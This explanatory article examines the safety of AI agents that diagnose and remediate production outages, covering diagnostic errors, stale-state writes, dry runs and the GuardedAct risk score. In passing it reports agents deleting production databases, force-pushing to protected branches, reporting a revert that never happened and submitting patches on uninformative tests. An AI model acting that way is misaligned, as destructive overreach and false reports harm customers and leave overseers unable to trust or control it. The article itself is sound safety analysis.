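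Causely has a commercial interest in the result, but people outside the company describe the same weakness. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still poor at separating causation from correlation. The engineer Craig Howard gives an example in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. After the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers gave their logs and code to Amazon Q, an AI assistant, and asked for the sequence of events. It pointed to a failure at 6:49:33, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so that failure was an effect of the outage. The assistant still saved time by narrowing the search.

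Part of the difficulty is that faults spread between services. A slow database makes the checkout service appear faulty, and the checkout may trigger the more prominent alert. *STAR* (2026) lists focusing on such downstream services and settling on one hypothesis too early among the typical errors of diagnostic agents. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites results from OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failure cases, in which agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues add that the agents found the complete set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

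It would help if an agent could tell when its diagnosis was weak. Its confidence estimates are calibrated if, for example, diagnoses given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that calibration alone is not enough. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose which diagnoses to trust.

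Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, asked several small and mid-sized open models to propose infrastructure changes and state their confidence. About 87% of the proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale, although about 40% would have been unsafe to carry out directly. Confidence distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance. This is partly because the unsafe cases depended on facts that the models had not been given, but a safety check has to handle exactly those cases.

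*ARGUS* (2026), a diagnostic system for Kubernetes, stopped using the model's self-reported confidence because it varied between runs of the same scenario. It now computes a confidence label from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted. This label is harder to inflate, but it measures how thorough the investigation was, and a thorough investigation can still reach the wrong answer.

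An attacker can also falsify telemetry, so the check needs to know where each fact came from.

### Collecting new evidence from running code

If an agent can't answer a question from the existing telemetry, it can sometimes take a new measurement. The strongest advocates of this approach are companies that sell tools for it. Lightrun's *What Is an AI SRE?* argues that ordinary telemetry contains only what engineers thought to record when they released the program. It usually omits the values of variables and the branch of the code that a request followed. To get them, engineers have to add logging, release the program again and wait for the fault to recur, perhaps several times.

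Lightrun instead inserts temporary probes into the program while it runs. The company's *How a Runtime Aware AI SRE Agent Transforms System Reliability* gives the example of a trading platform where fraud checks on large trades begin to fail after a release. The logs contain no errors, and the traces show requests completing normally. A probe captures the amount that the program is comparing with its threshold and shows that it is text instead of a number. The logs contain no errors because the comparison fails silently.

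The example is plausible because a bug like that can leave no trace in standard telemetry, but it is less clear how common such cases are. In Lightrun's survey, engineering directors and vice-presidents attributed 44% of failed investigations with AI and monitoring tools to missing data about program execution. The figure deserves some caution because the respondents were managers estimating causes, and a company that sells this data commissioned the question.

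*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) classifies a wrong diagnosis as a reasoning gap if the telemetry contained the signal and the agent missed it, and as data ambiguity only if no available source held the signal. New probes can fix data ambiguity, but they may not fix a reasoning gap, because an agent that overlooked the evidence it already had may well overlook the new evidence too.

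Zhao and colleagues, who are not selling a product, also favour collecting evidence on demand, but only when it would distinguish between competing explanations. They want each request to record the hypothesis it tests, its cost and whether the answer was complete. For the leaking checkout, a useful probe would identify which objects are piling up in memory, while another graph of total memory would add nothing. If the objects come from code added in the last release, the case for a rollback is much stronger.

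Probes use computing power on a service that may already be short of it, and a snapshot of a payment program's variables could contain card numbers. A tool that can insert code into production is also likely to attract attackers. Lightrun says its probes are read-only, run in a sandbox (a restricted environment that stops them altering the program) and leave an audit record, and that it controls who can use them. These are sensible requirements for any such product, but Lightrun's statement doesn't prove that its product meets them.

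Probing also takes time, because a probe captures nothing until the fault occurs again, and customers suffer while the agent waits. Google's system for adding context to alerts has about two minutes to gather facts, because any delay before mitigation is harmful.

### When a fact goes out of date

An agent reads the state of a system, decides what to do, perhaps waits for approval, and then acts. The system keeps changing in the meantime, so the agent may act on out-of-date information. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studied it in agents that operate web browsers, where the page can change while the model is deciding what to click. A remediation agent has the same problem, often with a longer delay, since it may run dozens of queries before acting.

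Stored facts can be much older. In an example from *StateWise* (2026), a coding agent's memory wrongly records a protected code branch as unprotected, so the agent force-pushes to it, which can overwrite other people's work. Blocking the push would prevent the damage once, but the false record would remain and could mislead the agent in its next task. The same problem developed more slowly with Amazon's outdated wiki page.

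An approval can also become outdated before the operation runs. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes an operation that waits for permission while a second session updates its target. The approval is genuine, but it applies to the target's earlier state. When the operation runs, it overwrites the newer state because it never checks the target's current version.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

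AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the best-documented recent failure of this kind, which involved ordinary automation and no AI agent. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs look it up in DNS, which gives them the address of one of its load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should receive. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently apply these plans to the DNS records, so the work continues if one copy fails.

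Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the names under which customers reach the service. This normally took little time, but on the night of 19 October one Enactor fell far behind. Enactors use a lock to take turns, and Howard says this one failed to get the lock several times in a row, backing off after each attempt. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint.

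The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had passed its check earlier, but the result was no longer valid. At about the same time, the second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now live, and this removed every address for the endpoint at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

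The automation could not repair the damage. Each update had to save the current plan as a rollback target, and Howard says the code could not handle a current plan that no longer existed. Many of the engineers' recovery tools also relied on a working Enactor. The engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes.

Other services took much longer to recover, partly because of another misleading check. AWS's load-balancing service was putting new servers into use before their network settings had fully arrived. Healthy servers therefore failed their health checks, left service, passed the next check and came back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity and caused a shortage. Engineers ended the shortage at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic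 failover, and AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

In another part of the recovery, a restart helped because it destroyed data held in memory. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had queued so many attempts to re-establish contact with them that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Engineers held back new work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. Nothing of value was lost, because the system could make those attempts again. If the queues had held customers' orders, the same restart would have deleted them and caused a second incident.

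### Rechecking at the moment of the write

The Enactor checked too early whether its plan was newer than the one in place. That check should be a condition of the write itself, so that the system installs a plan only if it is newer than the one in place at that moment. Many databases support such conditional writes, and so does Kubernetes. The system tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can replace the current plan in between. The clean-up also needed to delete a plan only if no live name pointed to it. Instead it went by the plan's age, which usually indicates that a plan is out of use but did not that night.

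DynamoDB's Enactors were already using a conditional write. According to Howard, every batch of DNS changes began by deleting and recreating the lock record, and the whole batch failed if the lock no longer belonged to that Enactor. A conditional write protects only the facts it tests, and this one tested who held the lock but not the age of the plan, which depended on the earlier check.

Zheng and colleagues tested this remedy on sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a failed job, rolling back a release or deleting an unused file. They made other programs change the same records while an agent's proposal was waiting. When they timed those changes to land between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. No writes were unsafe when the condition was part of the write itself.

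That timing was deliberately unfavorable. When changes arrived at random, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with a separate check immediately before the write. Without a check, 66% were unsafe in one busy configuration. Checking just before the write therefore removes most of the risk, at least while the gap between the check and the write stays short. The delayed Enactor shows how much can go wrong when that gap is long.

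A simpler safeguard is to block the write if the target's version number has changed since the agent read it. This also prevented the unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of the proposals for which the change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field. During an outage, every needless block prolongs the fault. Agents completed their task safely in 38.1% of cases with the version test and in 74.4% with explicit conditions.

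The version number should also come from the software that served the agent's read. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had received. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version by chance, and an unsafe write went through.

The weakness of explicit conditions is that somebody must think of them. Zheng and colleagues reserved five hazards that their conditions did not cover for testing, and all five got through every time. In one, another job began using a file just before the agent deleted it. Adding a test for references to the file caught those already on record, but missed one that another program was still writing when the deletion began. To catch that case, both programs had to take the same lock before proceeding.

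Agents also need to know why a write was blocked. When the message reported only a version change and the agent then read a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agent retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value.

For the leaking checkout service, a rollback is easy to protect. The agent can make it conditional on the leaking version still being live, so it won't overwrite a fix that a colleague released two minutes earlier. A restart is harder to protect because spare capacity depends on all 20 replicas and on traffic, which a lock can't keep constant. The agent can restart five replicas, wait until they are serving customers again, and recheck the load before restarting the next five.

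## Predicting the harm an action could do

A conditional write makes sure that the facts a fix relies on still hold when the fix runs, but it doesn't predict what the fix will do to the rest of the system. The easiest prediction to get comes from the tool that would make the change.

### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would change without making the change. In kubectl, the standard command-line program for Kubernetes, this takes one extra flag, which has two settings. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, client mode only prints the object that kubectl would send, without sending it to the cluster. In server mode, kubectl sends the request, and the cluster does everything except save the result.

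In a server-side dry run, a Kubernetes cluster checks permissions, rejects badly formed settings, fills in defaults, looks for conflicts and returns the object it would have saved. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real command, so an agent that can rehearse a deletion can also carry it out. To let an agent preview changes but never make them, an operator has to route the dry run through a separate program that holds the permission instead.

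*Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide from Knative, an add-on for running services on Kubernetes, lists what doesn't happen during a dry run: controllers don't act, no replicas start, and the cluster doesn't contact outside systems. A rollback to a version whose package has since been deleted could therefore pass, as could an order to delete ten checkout replicas in the afternoon, when the other ten can't carry the load.

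Terraform's plan command previews changes to sets of cloud resources. It reads their current state, compares it with the configuration files and lists what it would create, change or destroy. At DataTalks.Club, such a plan would have listed the network, the services and the database before the agent destroyed them. The plan might not have prevented their destruction, because the agent thought they were duplicates, and a plan doesn't show whether customers are using a resource. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made after a plan is created can alter its effect, so an old plan, like an old approval, needs to be checked again.

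CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, previews a deployment with a change set. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one, so it misses anything that people changed by hand, which they often do during an incident. Suppose an engineer doubles the checkout's memory limit as a stopgap but doesn't update the template. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a preview that also reads the live configuration, so it would show that the next deployment will restore the old limit. Somebody has to read this preview before executing the change set, because executing it undoes manual edits, even on resources that the new template doesn't change.

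A clean preview doesn't guarantee that the deployment will finish either (AWS, *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*). AWS (2025) added early tests for a few common causes of failure, such as invalid syntax and clashing names, but cloud providers have many other rules, some of them poorly documented.

*Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds rules that deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud must follow. For example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Terraform accepts a file that breaks this rule, and the failure appears only during deployment. During an outage, a deployment that stops halfway can leave engineers with a partial change to repair as well as the original fault. The tool guessed rules from public Terraform projects, then tested each guess by deploying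 two similar programs, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. It found more than 500 rules and over 200 public projects with bugs.

Some systems fill part of the gap by checking a proposed action against current conditions. *ARBITER* (2026), a repair system for Kubernetes, checks just before it runs an action whether the quota leaves room for extra capacity and whether removing a replica would break the service's disruption budget, which limits how many replicas may be out at once. It also checks the maintenance window and the number of other repairs under way. Of these checks, a standard dry run covers only the quota.

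*OpenKedge* (2026) compares proposed actions with a live map of AWS resources. In simulated tests, it blocked two correctly written commands, one to delete a machine that an agent had wrongly identified as unused and one to cut capacity at peak traffic. Two staged cases are weak evidence of how often the map is complete. The map also shows that other services depend on a machine, but not how badly losing it would affect them.

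### Copies of production

An agent learns more from running a fix somewhere harmless than from previewing it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tests AI-written templates by actually deploying them, because a template that names an outdated machine image can pass every earlier test. Testing a fix to a live service requires an environment that resembles production, and the data has usually been the hardest part to reproduce.

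Developers who wanted to test against real data had to get an administrator's approval, copy the database and remove personal details, according to HeadTopics' *AWS, 리인벤트 2026에서 오로라 PostgreSQL 신기능 공개* (2026), a Korean report on Amazon's December 2026 conference. At that conference, Amazon previewed database branching for Aurora PostgreSQL. It gives each agent an isolated version of a production database and masks sensitive data, MarketBeat reports. Databricks already sells a similar feature. It creates a branch in seconds because it doesn't copy the underlying data, according to Techzine's *Databricks makes serverless Postgres service Lakebase available*. Such a branch typically reads the original database's stored data and keeps only its own changes separately.

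In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, the agent's tests wiped production records. If the agent had run the tests on a branch of the database, they would have wiped a copy instead. An agent can also use a branch to count how many rows a deletion would remove.

But a branch has no customer traffic, so a test there can miss delays caused by locks. In PostgreSQL, many changes to a table's structure need an exclusive lock on the table. The agent gets this lock at once on a branch, but in production it may have to wait for a long-running report to finish, and every later query on that table then waits behind the agent. A change that took 50 milliseconds in the test can therefore block checkout for as long as the report runs. A branch also doesn't protect the original database if the agent can still reach it. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database from a staging environment.

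A more ambitious approach is to copy the whole system, creating what researchers call a digital twin. Two papers use digital twins to plan recovery from cyberattacks. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) builds an isolated replica of the affected machines, for instance from snapshots, and tries each proposed recovery action there to see whether it works. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also replays the suspected attack in the twin. If the replay doesn't produce the effects seen in the real system, the diagnosis is probably wrong.

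The same method would work on the leaking checkout. An engineer could start the suspect release in a twin, send it traffic and watch whether memory climbs, then do the same with the previous version. That would test both the diagnosis and the rollback. It would be slow, because a leak that takes two hours to show in production takes about as long in the twin unless somebody speeds up the traffic. The twin also mustn't charge real cards, so it needs an imitation bank, which may not fail in the ways the real one does.

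### Calculating the effect on a network

When copying the system is too slow or too expensive, software can calculate the effect of an action from a model of the system. The formula for the load on the remaining checkout replicas is a very small example. Much better models have existed for data-centre networks for years.

*NetPilot* (Wu, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft system that repairs datacenter networks by trial and error. It switches off or restarts a suspect component, and if the fault persists, it undoes the action and tries the next. This is tolerable only if each attempt does little harm, so the system's Impact Estimator checks every action beforehand and discards the unsafe ones.

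The estimator starts with a map of the network and a table of how much traffic each rack of servers sends to every other rack. It removes the suspect component from the map, works out the remaining routes, splits the traffic evenly among them and adds up the load on each link. From this it predicts how many servers would stay online, how many packets the network would lose and how busy the busiest link would be. The operators wanted the busiest link to stay below 90% utilization. For a restart, which takes minutes, the estimator assumes that traffic will resemble that of the last ten minutes. For a shutdown that may last several days, it uses the traffic of the last several days.

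Switching off more equipment can do less harm, which is counterintuitive. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one of the two cables in a bundle fails, and the surviving cable can't carry all the traffic. Switching off the whole bundle reroutes that traffic but overloads a second bundle that carries traffic in the other direction. Switching off the second bundle too prevents losses in both directions.

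Wu and colleagues also checked the predictions against measurements. When they switched off components in a test network, the estimator's error for the busiest link was at most 5% of the link's capacity. The operators' manual method was often off by more than 20% in the worst cases, because it covered only the network within one hop of the component. In one real incident, the operators wrongly estimated that a shutdown would be worse than doing nothing, so they delayed it for almost six hours.

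NetPilot's weakness was that it chose fixes by predicting how many packets would be lost, not how fast customers' connections would be. In *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) simulated a link that corrupts roughly one packet in 100,000. NetPilot switches the link off to reduce packet loss. The traffic then crowds onto the remaining links, and the speed that 99% of connections exceed falls from 15 megabits per second to 3.6. Leaving the faulty link on would have been much better for customers.

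In the simulation, a cut cable elsewhere then causes congestion. NetPilot responds by switching off more equipment, which leaves the speed at 3.17 megabits per second. Switching the slightly faulty link back on would have raised it to 14.2.

Namyar and colleagues' system, SWARM, instead estimates the speed and duration of customers' connections across many random samples of traffic and routes. The options it compares include doing nothing and undoing an earlier fix. Its choice was at most 9% worse than the best option for common failures, and at most 29% worse for more complicated failures. SWARM simplifies heavily because it has to work within minutes, but its estimates only need to put the options in the right order. For example, if it overestimated the damage from every option by a fifth, it would still choose the right one.

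That reasoning works for choosing between fixes, but not for deciding whether the best one is safe enough to run without a person. That decision depends on how much harm the fix could do, as well as how it ranks against the others.

### How GuardedAct scores a fix

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of prediction to AI agents that repair microservices. In its system, GuardedAct, a language model receives a diagnosis, the dependency graph and recent telemetry, and returns a ranked list of possible fixes. The model can choose from only five kinds of fix: restarting a service, draining it (sending it no new work), shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration. Each fix is a typed action, which names an operation and a target in a fixed format. Software can analyse typed actions far more easily than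 free-form shell commands, which might do anything.

GuardedAct then simulates each action in a sandbox, where a lightweight stand-in for each service replays the last five minutes of telemetry. The simulator applies the action to the target's stand-in and spreads the effects along the dependency graph for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher than just before the action, or its 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) is more than 50% higher.

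The blast radius of an action *a* is a sum over all services *s* within three hops of the target:

B(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

Here *w* is the service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. Cai and colleagues stop at three hops because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study.

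Suppose restarting the checkout would degrade three other services. The shop's front page (*w* = 0.9), degraded for 20 seconds, contributes 0.9 × 20/60 = 0.30 to the blast radius. The order service (*w* = 0.4), degraded for 30 seconds, contributes 0.20, and the cart (*w* = 0.5), degraded for 12 seconds, contributes 0.10. The total blast radius is 0.60.

The next step combines this figure with *r*, a reversibility score for the type of action, to give the rollback confidence:

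RC(*a*) = 1 − (B(*a*) / B<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

B<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the same incident. GuardedAct executes an action if its RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. Operators can change that threshold.

Suppose the model also proposes a rate limit with a blast radius of 0.30 and a configuration rollback with a blast radius of 0.15. The restart has the largest blast radius, so its RC is 1 − 1 × 0.90 = 0.10. With an RC this low, it goes to a person. The rate limit's RC is 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725 and the rollback's is 1 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.975, so either may run.

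Cai and colleagues set the reversibility scores from 30 hand-labelled recoveries. The other columns follow from the formula.

| Action | Reversibility *r* | RC if it is the most harmful candidate | RC at half the harm of the worst | Largest share of B<sub>max</sub> at which it still runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Any |
| Rate limit | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 73% |
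| Traffic shift | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 57% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 44% |

### What the experiment found

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application from DeathStarBench, an open-source collection of test systems, with 30 replicas in all. They ran 500 trials, 100 for each of five injected faults: an overloaded processor, a five-second delay in one service, a memory leak, an invalid rate-limit setting and erratic delays on the way to a database. They counted a trial as a recovery if the system was healthy again within five minutes. They measured collateral damage as the percentage of previously unaffected services that got worse after the fix.

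| Method | Recovery | Collateral damage | Mean time to recovery | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rule for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Typed actions, no sandbox | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The sandbox added an average of 8.2 seconds per action, which is a small drawback if the results hold up. But more than half of the improvement came from limiting the model to five typed actions, without any simulation (third row). That limit accounts for 11.4 of the 20.4 percentage points by which collateral damage fell, and for 14 of the 23.4 points by which recovery rose.

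Cai and colleagues don't explain who reviewed the escalated actions or how long the reviews took. At Google, an on-call engineer has five minutes just to acknowledge a page, so a mean recovery time of 61.4 seconds can't include much human review. Perhaps GuardedAct moved on to a lower-risk candidate, or perhaps the experiment assumed instant approval. If it assumed instant approval, recovery would take longer in practice for an operator whose engineers are asleep.

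### Problems with the score

A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, whatever the simulation predicts. GuardedAct will therefore never send one to a person at the default threshold, or at any threshold in the range Cai and colleagues tried (0.3 to 0.9), even if every nearby service fails for the full minute in the sandbox. This is a bad action to exempt from human review, because a configuration error can take down everything that reads the setting before anybody reverses it.

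Dividing by B<sub>max</sub> causes a different problem. If the model proposes only one action, that action is automatically the worst candidate, so its blast radius cancels out and its score equals *r*. A lone restart scores 0.10 and goes to a person even if it would disturb almost nothing, while a lone configuration rollback scores 0.90 and runs even if it would disturb everything. (If the only candidate has a blast radius of zero, the formula divides zero by zero.)

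The score also depends on how harmful the other suggested actions are. The checkout restart, with a blast radius of 0.60, scored 0.10 and went to a person. If the model also suggests a traffic shift with a blast radius of 2.0, the restart's share of the maximum drops to 30%, its score rises to 0.73, and it runs, even though the restart itself hasn't changed. Relative harm works for SWARM because SWARM only ranks options, but GuardedAct uses it to decide whether an action can run.

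Dividing by a fixed reference value would remove this effect. Cai and colleagues could base this value on the 50 past incidents they already use to label each blast radius as low, medium or high, although their decision formula doesn't use the label.

Some of the published results are also hard to reconcile. Cai and colleagues report that removing the rollback-confidence gate, so that risky actions run unchecked, lowers recovery by 14 to 20 points. That would put recovery at roughly 67% to 73%, below the 78% for the version with neither gate nor sandbox. They also report that loosening the gate raises recovery, from 65% at a threshold of 0.9 to 94% at 0.3, where GuardedAct escalates only 5% of actions. Both results can be true only if letting through that last 5% lowers recovery by more than 20 points. This is possible, but it would be a very sharp drop, and Cai and colleagues don't mention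 one. The harm figures also conflict, though by less. Harm is reported as below 4% for thresholds from 0.55 to 0.70, but the main results show 5.2% collateral damage at 0.6. Cai and colleagues may have measured harm differently in the two places.

They also do not compare the simulated degradation with what happened when the actions ran, a comparison Wu and colleagues made for NetPilot. The overall results suggest that the sandbox helps, but they do not show how accurate it is. Its stand-ins replay old telemetry and contain none of the real program, so they cannot show whether an action would lose unsaved orders. One simulated minute is also too short to show a queue that takes ten minutes to fill.

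The sandbox also relies on a complete dependency graph, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A missing caller adds nothing to the sum, so gaps like those Dang and colleagues found make an action look safer than it is.

The formula also leaves out whether the fix would work. Cai and colleagues concede that GuardedAct can execute an action that looks safe in the sandbox but targets the wrong service. The scoring may even favour such mistakes. Suppose the diagnosis wrongly identifies the shop's little-used gift-wrapping service as the cause of the slow checkout. Hardly anything calls that service, so restarting it has a blast radius close to zero and scores almost 1, provided some other candidate looks worse. Restarting the checkout would disturb busy services and score badly. GuardedAct would therefore restart the gift-wrapping service at once and refer the checkout restart to a person, while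 the checkout kept leaking.

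## Testing a code or configuration patch before full release

GuardedAct can simulate a restart because restarts all do much the same thing. A code patch can change anything the program does, and a dependency graph and five minutes of old telemetry contain no information about the new code. The main way to find out how a patched program behaves is to run it, first in tests and then on a small share of live traffic.

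Suppose the agent patches the memory leak in the new checkout release instead of rolling the release back. It finds that the release never discards abandoned carts, so it adds a line that deletes any cart after ten idle minutes. Memory use levels off, but the shop promises to keep carts for an hour, and a customer who returns after fifteen minutes finds an empty cart.

| Step | What a good result shows | What it can miss | Would it catch the cart patch? |
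|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault on the old code | The test detects this fault | Other ways to trigger the fault | No, it only prepares the next step |
| Run the same test on the patched code | This trigger no longer works | A patch that breaks a feature to stop the symptom | No, memory stays flat |
| Run the existing tests | Behaviour that somebody already tested still works | Everything else | No, if every test pays within seconds |
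| Compare old and new behaviour | The versions agree on the inputs tried | Inputs nobody tried | Only if a test session pauses for over ten minutes |
| Run tests by a separate author | The patch fits a second reading of the requirements | Mistakes that both authors share | Yes, if the tester knows about the one-hour promise |
| Release to a small share of traffic | Real customers see no clear rise in errors | Rare and slow faults | Only if the trial lasts long enough and somebody counts lost carts |

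### Reproducing the fault

A test is evidence about a fault only if it fails on the faulty program. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent writes a test that checks only whether the output is text, which would have passed before the patch too.

Xu and Wu recorded the checks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran while it repaired 110 real bugs, then reran each check on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% carried no information about the bug, typically because they passed on the faulty code as well. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than this. Such checks still show that the patch hasn't broken whatever they cover.

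Rerunning the checks takes a median of 11 seconds per repair. When Xu and Wu told the agent which of its checks also passed on the faulty code, the share of patches with only irrelevant evidence fell by 7.8 percentage points more than after a general reminder. The share of bugs the agent repaired did not detectably change. The reruns may therefore be more useful to whoever decides whether to accept the patch than to the agent that writes it.

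*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which the patch is removed and the fault must return. This helps rule out other reasons the fault might have disappeared, such as a test server restarting. All 23 patches in its small trial passed, but the results came from the agent's own transcript, and the researchers did not repeat the runs. A safety check should run these tests itself, since the agent on Cloudflare Workers reported a revert that never happened.

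Some faults are intermittent, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a patch works. If a fault appears in one run out of five, a patch that doesn't fix it will still pass ten runs in a row about 11% of the time.

### Patches that stop only the symptom

Passing the reproduction test shows only that one trigger no longer works. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much that test misses. They gave agents 112 old security-related bugs from open-source projects and ran three sets of tests on each patch: the original exploit, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers had added with their own fix. The agents never saw the developers' tests.

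| Anthropic model | Stops the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' tests | Exploit-stopping patches that fail the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

One of the bugs was in the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function crashed when one of its two inputs was a list. A defensive patch that rejects any input of an unexpected type stops the crash and passes the existing tests. But it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of a number and text that PHP deliberately accepts. Websites that rely on such calls would break after the security update.

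A patch that fails the developers' tests isn't always wrong, because the tests may require one particular design. *CodeMechanic* (2026) avoids this problem by having people read the patches. Of 51 patches that stopped the exploit, they judged 34 acceptable as mitigations, and 17 of those also matched the developers' repair. The 17 they rejected, a third of the total, broke something the program was supposed to do. That share is close to the figure for Opus 4.7, though the two studies measured different things. Newer models probably do better, since the gap in the table was already narrowing.

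A patch can also be too narrow. In *P2Patch* (2026), an attacking program searched for new ways to exploit 101 vulnerabilities after a patch had passed its checks, and succeeded in 41% of runs. Patching again after each successful attack raised scores on a separate set of attacks from 0.78 to 0.85 on one measure and from 0.42 to 0.63 on another, but many attacks still worked.

Testers can look for such gaps by fuzzing, which means running the program on many automatically varied inputs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes fuzzing as a stronger check than repeating the original exploit, but warns that it can miss a path that still reaches the defect.

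### Existing tests and changed behaviour

In Le and colleagues' results, existing tests passed almost every patch, including most of those that the developers' tests rejected, partly because nobody wrote the existing tests with the new fault in mind. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), general tests already in the projects caught 5 of 29 real bugs, while tests that a language model wrote after seeing the bug and its fix caught 20. The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, but it supports adding a test for the fault with every patch.

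It also helps to run all the existing tests, not just those that look relevant. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews PatchDiff, an audit of 877 agent-written patches. All had passed the selected tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues. Running every available developer test showed that 68 of the patches were wrong.

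PatchDiff then generated new inputs and compared each patched program with the developers' own fix. It found suspicious differences in behaviour for 260 patches, and the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of these. Reviewers inspected 77 of the differences and judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Comparing behaviour therefore finds many problems that tests miss, but judging the differences takes a lot of work.

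An agent repairing a live service has no developers' fix to compare its patch with, so it can compare the patched program only with the previous version. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that makes this comparison. When an engineer submits a change, the system generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. It generates many because most won't find a serious fault, but false alarms slow the engineers down. When the change is a repair, some of the differences are intended. For example, a test that abandons a cart and waits fifteen minutes would fail if the patched checkout had deleted the cart, and somebody would still have to know whether the shop meant to delete it.

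The software that reads test results can also make mistakes. The audit by Wu and colleagues cites a study that corrected errors in how SWE-bench's software read its test logs, and these corrections alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. A safety check should therefore confirm that the expected tests ran, because a skipped test can look like a passing one.

### Tests by a separate author

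An agent that misunderstands the fault will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding. If it wrongly treats ten minutes as long enough to keep a cart, it will test that carts disappear after ten minutes. Xu and Wu cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which tests written after exposure to faulty code caught fewer faults than independent tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing tests from a model that has seen the code with tests from a model that has seen only the task description.

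In an experiment in the audit by Wu and colleagues, some first-attempt patches passed AI-generated tests but failed tests that the researchers had held back. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the held-back tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Both models are old, and the higher percentages don't mean that revision made them worse, because more patches passed the generated tests after revision. But the results show why a test used to guide a patch can't also serve as an independent check on it.

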